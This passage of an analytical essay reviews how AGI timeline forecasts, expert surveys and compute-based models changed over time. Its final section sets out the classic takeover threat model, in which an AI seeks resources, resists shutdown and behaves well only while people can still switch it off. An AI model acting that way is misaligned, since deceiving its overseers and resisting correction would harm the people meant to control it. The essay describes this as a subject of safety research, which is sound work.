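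Brain-based forecasts were much older than the scaling laws. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each settled on the late 2020s. These forecasts compared computers with the brain's operations per second. Cotra instead asked how much compute it would take to *train* something as capable as a brain. That number is far larger, and nobody could be sure how to calculate it, so she used several estimates, called "anchors".

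| Anchor | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does between birth and adulthood |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network that computes about as much per second as a brain, with feedback after seconds |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after years |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes |
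| Evolution | The computation in all animal nervous systems over the history that led to humans |

The three neural-network anchors multiply the same quantities:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the computation the network does per second. H is the horizon, the number of seconds the network has to run before it learns whether it did well. D is the number of such trials it needs, which grows with the number of parameters. Scaling experiments inform the estimate of D. Because a year contains about 30 million seconds, training a system that can learn only from year-long projects takes about 30 million times as much compute as training it on one-second tasks.

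Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all too low. The evolution anchor attracted the most ridicule, since almost all of its roughly 10⁴¹ operations took place in nematode worms. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander points out that dropping the strange anchors hardly changes the estimate, because the high and low ones roughly cancel. The result is still close to a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

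Next she estimated how fast developers would approach the requirement. She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of a large country's GDP. She also expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. At those rates, spending, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 41%, 32% and 30% a year, respectively. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year, would therefore grow about 2.4-fold a year.

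The date then follows from a division:

years to wait = log(compute required / compute available) / log(yearly growth)

Suppose AGI takes 10³⁵ operations to train with 2020 algorithms. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³, so developers would need 11.5 orders of magnitude more. The table varies only the yearly growth.

| Growth of effective compute per year | Years after 2020 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 28.9 | 2049 |
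| 3.6-fold | 20.7 | 2041 |
| 10.7-fold | 11.2 | 2031 |

Cotra's own calculation used rates that changed over time and a wide range of requirements, but her median was also around 2050. The example shows that the date is more sensitive to the growth rate than to the compute needed to train AGI. At 2.5-fold growth, cutting the compute needed by a factor of a thousand brings the date forward by seven and a half years. Raising the growth rate about fourfold brings it forward by almost eighteen. A modest error in the growth rate can therefore shift the date by decades, whereas a forecaster who is badly wrong about the brain can still get a reasonable date.

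Holden Karnofsky, who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013 and was by then at Open Philanthropy, summarised the report for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* on Cold Takes. He called it the most informative forecast he knew of, but considered its many uncertain assumptions a weakness.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events such as the arrival of Chinchilla and other new models that year. ChatGPT can't have been the reason, because it appeared in November 2022, after she had shortened her forecast. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quoted her explanation and suspected that social pressure had shaped her first answer, since the revision followed the general mood and came from about five adjustments, none of them a plain increase in algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that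 he had looked into the idea and come to believe it less, because Cotra had almost no data on algorithms to choose from.

### Davidson's model and its 2025 update

Cotra's division assumes that people do all the research until AGI arrives. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, dropped that assumption in 2023. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes his model, in which AI does a growing share of the research and so speeds up its own development. His full report, on the website of Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's present name), defines the effective compute of the largest training run as software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

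Davidson's central estimate was that AI able to do all economic tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by their value. Going from 1% to 20% would take 100 times as much. Effective compute grows faster as investors "wake up" to the profits and spend more, and as AI joins the research. In his model, doubling the research effort on software yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. While people do the research, this gives steady progress. Once AI does it, more efficient software amounts to more researchers, and because 1.25 is greater than 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, unless something else, such as computers for experiments, runs short. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected AI to go from 20% to 100% of tasks in about three years and to become clearly superhuman within a year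 after that.

Adding this loop brought the forecast forward by about a decade. Alexander gives Davidson's median as 2043. John Crox, who updated the model in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), gives the original model's date for full automation as about 2040.

The table shows Crox's comparison of the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. The 1.9 comes from multiplying the growth settings he lists for physical compute, and the other figures are his own rounded numbers.

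| Growth per year | Davidson's settings | Epoch's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1.9-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | about 2.5-fold | about 12-fold |

Alexander's 2026 article popularized a slightly different version of this comparison. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6-fold a year and that actual growth was 10.7-fold. The 10.7 figure is sound because it combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with 3.0-fold growth from algorithms. But the "expected" 3.6 appears to be the measured growth in physical compute, copied by mistake. Crox's 2.5 better reflects what Davidson's model assumed, and using it widens the gap between expected and actual growth.

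Alexander blames the error almost entirely on algorithms. This may well be right for Cotra's forecast. He recalls that she predicted the size of 2025's largest model almost exactly, because she assumed that companies would soon start spending far more. His explanation fits Davidson's model less well. By Crox's numbers, physical compute grew about 2.1 times faster than the model assumed and algorithms improved about 2.3 times faster, so the two contributed almost equally to the error.

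Crox made two changes to Davidson's model to reach his forecast of AGI in 2030, though Alexander mentions only the use of Epoch's numbers. Faster growth alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He judged that the systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and counted forward from there using Davidson's spacing. That cut alone gives 2032, and both changes together give late 2028. After allowing for optimistic and pessimistic cases, Crox put the average at 2030.

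The 2.5% share is the weakest number in the update. Crox supported it with tests in which AI agents did as well on research-engineering problems as skilled people given about four hours, but he admitted that it was hard to ground in data. If the right share had been 0.25%, the requirement would have been several times higher. His optimistic case assumed a share of 10% and had AI automating everything by the end of 2026. That has not happened, but his central case, in which half of AI research is automated in 2027, is still possible.

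### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra warned in her report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They rebuilt six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

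She then reduced this to about 30%, because researchers had been able to work directly on image recognition, while nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI, let alone optimise for it. She also thought transformative AI might need separate advances in several areas. These reasons were sensible, but they moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Keeping the 68% wouldn't have made the forecast accurate either, since the worked example gives 2043 with physical compute growing 1.9-fold a year.

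Alexander's explanation is that measured progress depends heavily on the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and the large savings in compute had already been made. Large gains were still possible on tasks at the edge of what AI could do, and measured progress on such tasks can be ten times as fast.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the training compute needed to reach the same capability with and without a new technique. The ratio is the efficiency gain, so if a model trained with the technique matches an older one on a third of the compute, the gain is 3. Epoch estimates a threefold gain per year for language models, but the estimate rests on limited data and can't separate better algorithms from better training text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Combined with 3.6-fold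 growth in physical compute, a sixfold gain moves the date in the worked example to around 2029.

Treating every improvement as a multiplier on compute is a simplification. In an example Crox credits to David Schneider-Joseph, the transformer beats older network designs at the sizes developers now use but loses to them when the models are small, so its measured gain depends on model size. Other improvements help only some families of models. An average over many such improvements can describe the past decade well without predicting how much the next technique will help.

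### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, attacked the whole method in 2021. He thought nobody could use the brain's computation to estimate the cost of building AGI, because nobody knew how AGI would work and averaging uninformed guesses doesn't produce an informed one. He also cited "Platt's Law", a joking rule that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median of about 2050, published in 2020, fits it. Someone forecasting flight in 1900 by extrapolating from existing machines would have missed the invention that mattered, and Yudkowsky expected AI to have a similar one. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that the failure of earlier brain-based forecasts does little to undermine Cotra's, and that her report should inform views about timelines but not settle them.

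Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right about the date but mostly wrong about the reason. No new paradigm has replaced large neural networks trained on text, and the scaling laws have mostly held. He considers the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 a possible exception, but thinks the change was too small to count. That is debatable, because none of Cotra's inputs describes letting a model think for longer before it answers, which became one of the main ways to improve a model's performance. Still, training compute did not become irrelevant, as Yudkowsky's comparison with flight would have implied it would.

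But Yudkowsky also made an argument that didn't depend on a particular invention. If known methods were going to take until the 2050s, thousands of researchers would spend those decades looking for better ones, and some would probably succeed. So AGI should come earlier than the forecast whether or not deep learning was enough. This holds up well as a criticism of Cotra's median. His doubts about the anchors are harder to judge, since there is still no AGI whose training compute could be compared with them. Alexander finds it reassuring that the corrected model gives 2030, which "matches the current vibes," but agreement with other people's forecasts is weak support.

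The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate report rested on one assumption, that Moore's Law (the long trend towards cheaper computation) would continue. If computers keep getting cheaper for long enough, even simulating evolution eventually becomes affordable. Alexander disagrees, because the model usefully calculates *when* that would happen, and because AGI now seems likely to arrive before the trend ends. But nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and that she had spent her time on the wrong things. This turned out to be the most accurate remark in the debate because, as the worked example shows, a single growth rate can affect the forecast more than most of the biological estimates.

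Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had the most practical objection. Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide probability distribution but used single values for the price of computation and the pace of algorithmic progress. Her forecast was therefore too narrow, with less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Hobbhahn also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, though he had two more years of data. He was right on both points. If Cotra had used a range for algorithmic progress that included a threefold improvement each year, her median might still have been late, but her model would have given a higher probability to a date around 2030.

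### Measuring tasks by their length

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, introduced a measure that doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software-related tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% gives much shorter horizons but about the same growth rate.

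METR's horizon has a similar name to Cotra's, but it is a test result, while hers was an assumption about how AI would have to learn. Alexander uses METR's result to judge Cotra's assumption. He thinks the right horizon lies between her short and long anchors, because models already do most tasks that take people seconds and AGI probably doesn't need feedback on projects lasting years.

In early 2026 Alexander put the horizon at about six hours and the doubling time at about five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours in early 2028, after nearly five doublings, and a working year in about the middle of 2029. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to start improving itself in earnest.

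It is less clear how far such a projection applies to ordinary work. Real projects involve colleagues, vague instructions and old code, while a test needs a definite way to mark the result. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), an interview with a METR researcher, deals largely with how realistic the tasks are and what it costs to measure them. Long tasks are the hardest to test because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on them. The measure is therefore least certain for long tasks, which are the ones forecasters most want to use it for.

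Horizons can also be tied back to compute. METR had plotted them only against release dates. To fill that gap, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* matched them with Epoch's estimates of training compute, and found that ten times the compute was associated with tasks about five times as long. The "kind of" is needed because models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so the comparison also attributes the gains from those algorithms to compute.

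### AI 2027 and after

The best-known forecast of this period, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month as its AI takes over AI research. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. Alexander, another of the five authors, is the blogger who later scored Cotra's report, so he was not a detached judge of short forecasts when he did so.

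Compute trends still shaped the AI 2027 scenario. GPT-4 had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the first agent from the fictional company OpenBrain uses 200 times as many. Many readers took 2027 as a prediction of when AGI would arrive. The AI Futures Project thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but its members' median estimates were somewhat later because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a little before it. The group added a note explaining this in November 2025.

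The group then built a formal model, which they trace back to Moravec's work through Cotra's and Davidson's. It keeps effective compute and Davidson's feedback loop, but uses a measured trend instead of a comparison with the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update, the first version used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

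The forecasts changed much more in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74), which by its estimate was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

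They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. They give a 35% to 65% chance that a stronger system, able to automate all white-collar work and closer to what most people mean by AGI, will arrive before 2028. The table lists how they dated the superhuman AI researcher.

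| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's November estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the growing speed-up per point on a combined benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's chart of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
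| Extension of staff reports about how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The six methods agree to within about a year and a half, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they share much of their input. Several start from METR's estimate of progress at one company, and others rely on what Anthropic or its staff report about themselves. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warned of possible errors. Their model had also just badly underestimated the pace of progress, as Cotra's had, and they hadn't settled on an explanation. These underestimates are some reason to take the new dates seriously, though Crox's optimistic case shows that forecasts can also overestimate the pace.

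Other compute-based models still give later dates. Early in 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that these models' central estimates fell in the 2030s, and that hardly anyone outside the teams that build the models had tested them. Weather forecasters learn from thousands of past forecasts, but no AGI forecast has yet come true, so nobody can check how well any method is calibrated.

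The November dates are sensitive to a single estimate from METR. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration across that range, its own contribution could be between about 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. Lifland and colleagues used 1.2-fold for May, so at the low end AI's contribution would hardly have grown in six months, and most of the case for moving the forecast would disappear.

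## When expert surveys and public forecasts moved

Only a few dozen people built or debated the compute models, and many of them knew each other. It takes surveys from before and after the scaling papers to find out whether AI researchers in general shortened their timelines (their probability distributions over when AGI or a similar threshold will arrive). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran such surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey is the most useful here because it took place that summer, two years after GPT-3 and a few months after Chinchilla, but before ChatGPT.

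### One year, then thirteen

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents are supposed to consider only feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2023 answers with the earlier ones. The sample sizes in the table come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

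| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |

The median forecast moved by one year between the first two surveys, even though the first scaling laws, GPT-3 and Chinchilla all came out in that period. It then moved by thirteen years in little more than a year.

The first announcement of the 2022 figures made the earlier change look bigger than it was. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) put the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2059, which AI Impacts later corrected to 2060, and noted that the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37 since the 2016 survey. Six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the two surveys.

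Still, researchers can change their minds even if their forecast date stays the same. Someone who gave HLMI a small chance of arriving before 2022 and saw that it hadn't should push their median back a little. Interpolating between the 2016 answers puts this shift at about three years, so a group that had learned nothing else would have said roughly 2064. By that estimate, researchers shortened their timelines by about four years between 2016 and 2022. No survey ran in between, so we can't tell from this series whether opinion jumped after GPT-3 and then settled back.

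AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey in October, after a year that included the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and the first two versions of Claude, as well as two widely signed open letters about AI risk. It also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. They didn't ask respondents why their forecasts had changed. The scaling papers are unlikely to be the direct cause, because by the summer of 2022 most of the field had had more than a year to absorb GPT-3's results and forecasts had barely changed.

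Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Researchers already expected AI to do most of these tasks within a decade, which left less room for a large shift. But some researchers must have changed their forecasts for AGI more than their forecasts for the tasks leading up to it.

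Their views on what would happen after HLMI hardly changed. In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% thought it likely or quite likely that AI doing research would set off an explosion of further progress. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found the same percentage. In both years the median respondent gave a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology within two years of HLMI, and a 5% chance that HLMI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median chance of an extremely good outcome did fall, from 20% to 10%. The forecasts by Davidson and the AI Futures Project depend largely on how much AI contributes to its own development. Most of the researchers surveyed doubted that this feedback would be so strong, both before and after ChatGPT's release.

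AI researchers surveyed in 2023 rated cheaper computing as only somewhat more important to progress than other inputs. Grace and colleagues asked them how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with only half as much of each of five inputs. Researchers thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms least, but the answers were fairly close together. Suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, so some may have misread the question.

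### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents were instead asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey. The 2023 date is 69 years later than the one for HLMI, even though the two questions seem similar, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

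The raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out, make the disagreement plainer. These are the median responses from 2023:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 50%? | 20 years | 70 years |
| What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% | 0% |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
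| What is the chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations)? | 50% | 10% |

Respondents to an AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 40 years, but a 10% chance that they would be able to do every job within 50. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

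The column for tasks contains a second inconsistency. Researchers asked to name a year for a 50% chance typically said 20 years from now, while others, asked how likely it was within 20 years, typically said 30%. In every survey, AI Impacts has found that asking for probabilities at fixed years produces later forecasts. It gives both groups equal weight as a compromise, because nobody knows which method is more accurate.

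Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. The question about occupations came after questions on truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through real jobs may make full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have considered physical work only when they thought about jobs, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to.

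The question's wording therefore affects the forecasts by far more than the thirteen-year change that made the news. It matters less for the direction of change, because forecasts under both wordings moved earlier. On the occupations question, which can be compared directly with 2016, the median answer for a 50% chance fell from 100 years in 2016 to 70 years in 2023. Even the more cautious group in 2023, the researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years, had a combined forecast of 34 years until HLMI, shorter than the 37 years for all respondents combined in 2022.

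The familiar date of 2047 also depends on some arithmetic. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, F, through each person's three points and averages the curves:

F(year) = (F₁(year) + F₂(year) + … + Fₙ(year)) / n

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would be useless because a few people gave such large numbers that the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labour is about 784,000 years.

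Adamczewski argues for changing several of these steps. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so can't always pass through three points. One respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years ended up with a curve that gave 99.98%. Such errors have little effect on the total. His more important changes are to combine the two questions and to take the median of the individual curves instead of their mean. Together these give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that using the median is. A fair objection is that two questions with answers 69 years apart may not be measuring one belief, in which case the 2073 date doesn't represent anyone's forecast. But his complaint that people quote the date for tasks far more often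 than the one for occupations is reasonable, as is his advice to show how much experts disagree. A quarter of them gave a chance below 1% for automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

### Who answers

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts emailed everyone it could find who had published at the six venues in 2022. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of the people reached answered at least one question. AI Impacts paid participants $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong feelings about AI risk would have no special reason to accept or refuse.

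Critics of the survey often suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good evidence against this for the answers about risk. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so roughly 10% at most were safety researchers. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as respondents overall.

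The low response rate may have skewed the forecast dates. AI Impacts found that people who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the usual rate and expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest, so a balanced sample would probably give a slightly earlier date. Authors with more than 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the usual rate. But comparing nationality or seniority can't show whether the 85% who didn't reply included, for example, many people who think forecasting AGI is a waste of time. Nonresponse affects the forecast date more than the change between surveys, provided the same sorts of people decline each time. That may have changed after ChatGPT, and newly excited respondents could account for some of the thirteen-year shift, though nothing in the published figures suggests that they account for most of it.

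For its next survey, AI Impacts collected answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024, but it did not publish them until September 2026, under a title that includes the words "sooner than we thought". Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI. In 2023 the share was 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. He adds that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, and guesses that the numbers would be higher now.

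### Superforecasters and other panels

AI researchers know the technology, but predicting dates is a different skill. Superforecasters have an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of them, along with AI experts and members of the public. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so they aren't the same population as the AI Impacts respondents.

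The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the AGI forecasts the panel made between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and their median year, on the same assumption, was 2047.

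The 2050 median leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century that AGI exists. With that chance included, an overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' unconditional median is around 2057 or 2058. The forecast is also for when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

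This is later than the 2047 date that AI researchers gave in 2023 for machines that could do every task, including physical work. The two forecasts come from different people and use different thresholds and methods, so the later date is not evidence that experts lengthened their timelines in between. The AI Impacts surveys show that wording alone can change forecasts substantially.

Asking the same people twice gives a better measure of change. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Both increases were modest given how quickly AI improved over those nine months.

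### How the forecasts turned out

None of the AGI dates can be scored yet, but many shorter forecasts can. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of them with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and Todd found that what they predicted would happen in six months mostly happened in six to eighteen months.

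Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In December 2024 the median forecast for solving such a problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026.

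Progress on software tasks was also faster than the panel expected. When the spring survey opened, AI's time horizon at 80% reliability was about 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Todd offers two explanations for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Both mistakes would make a forecaster slow to react to scaling results, which typically look unimpressive until scores are high.

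Todd published his tally in October 2026, when many of the forecasts still had more than two months to run, so it may undercount those that were too high. A forecast that is too low can fail as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't fail until the deadline. His own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which he admits may be too high, could not yet have failed. Todd had also argued publicly in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the results favor his own view. Neither point is nearly enough to explain a gap between 32% and 94%.

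Forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Underestimating progress on benchmarks therefore doesn't prove that people have underestimated how soon machines will be able to do every job. But it weakens the case for treating a panel's forecast of 2050 as the cautious, neutral estimate, since the same kinds of forecasters have recently underestimated progress on most of the technical questions that can be checked.

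### Safety researchers

The forecasts in the previous section came mostly from people in or near AI safety, and their dates are much earlier than those of AI researchers at large. Part of the difference is selection, since someone who expects AGI in ten years has far more reason to spend a career preparing for it than someone who expects it in 2100. A poll of safety researchers would therefore give early dates even if nobody in the field had ever changed their mind. But people who study a question closely may also see the answer sooner. The difference in dates isn't enough to separate these explanations, but it is a reason never to quote one group's median as the view of "AI experts" in general.

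The gap widened in November 2026, when METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who isn't a safety researcher, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had answered six months before METR's estimate, so its forecast of 2050 may already be out of date.

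The two groups also seem to have changed their forecasts at different times. Gwern argued from the scaling curves in 2020, and Cotra brought her median forecast forward by about a decade in 2022, before ChatGPT. The wider field's median was still 2060 that summer. Two well-known forecasters are too few to represent a group, and new models were not Cotra's main reason for the change. If the scaling papers directly shortened anyone's timelines, they probably did so within this small circle, years before most AI researchers shortened theirs.

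## How the expected dangers changed

Safety researchers changed their account of the danger as well as its date. Most of them started from a threat model that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had developed in the 2000s, and that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out most fully. It goes roughly like this:

1. Programmers give a system a goal, and the goal they write down differs slightly from what they want.
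2. The system becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design. Each improvement helps it find the next, and it goes from below human ability to far above it within months or even days.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and hard to reach after a shutdown. So the system tries to gather resources and keep running, whatever its goal is.
4. While people can still switch it off, it behaves well.
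5. Once they can't, it stops pretending, and the slip in the written goal decides what happens to the world.

MIRI began with mathematics largely because it expected a sudden jump in intelligence. If AI went from harmless to unstoppable with no stage in between, researchers could not study a moderately dangerous system first, and the theory would have to be right before the machine existed.

Language models fit this picture badly. No programmer gave GPT-3 a goal in the old sense, because training only adjusted it to predict text better. Its successors improved over years, mostly in public, as companies spent more. They could also discuss what people want sensibly and at length long before they could carry out tasks such as booking a flight. The newer threat models came before the scaling papers. Christiano made his case for gradual progress in 2018 and 2019, and "Risks from Learned Optimization",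 the best-known account of goals that emerge from training, came out in June 2019, seven months before OpenAI's first scaling paper. The scaling results gave these ideas some evidence and a real kind of system to apply to.

### How sudden would it be?

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the subject with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected many small advances spread across many firms rather than one project pulling ahead of the rest. *What just happened?* places Christiano partly on Hanson's side. Christiano accepted that general intelligence would matter enormously and disputed only the path to it.

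Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even this takeoff is slow only relative to the one Yudkowsky expected. Christiano argued mainly that, because many people would be trying to build useful AI, somebody would build a slightly worse but still very valuable system before anyone built one that transformed the economy.

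Yudkowsky pointed to evolution, noting that a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and that only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for technology, so large improvements in that ability were still easy to make. He argued that AI developers look for useful abilities at every stage, so they shouldn't miss such improvements.

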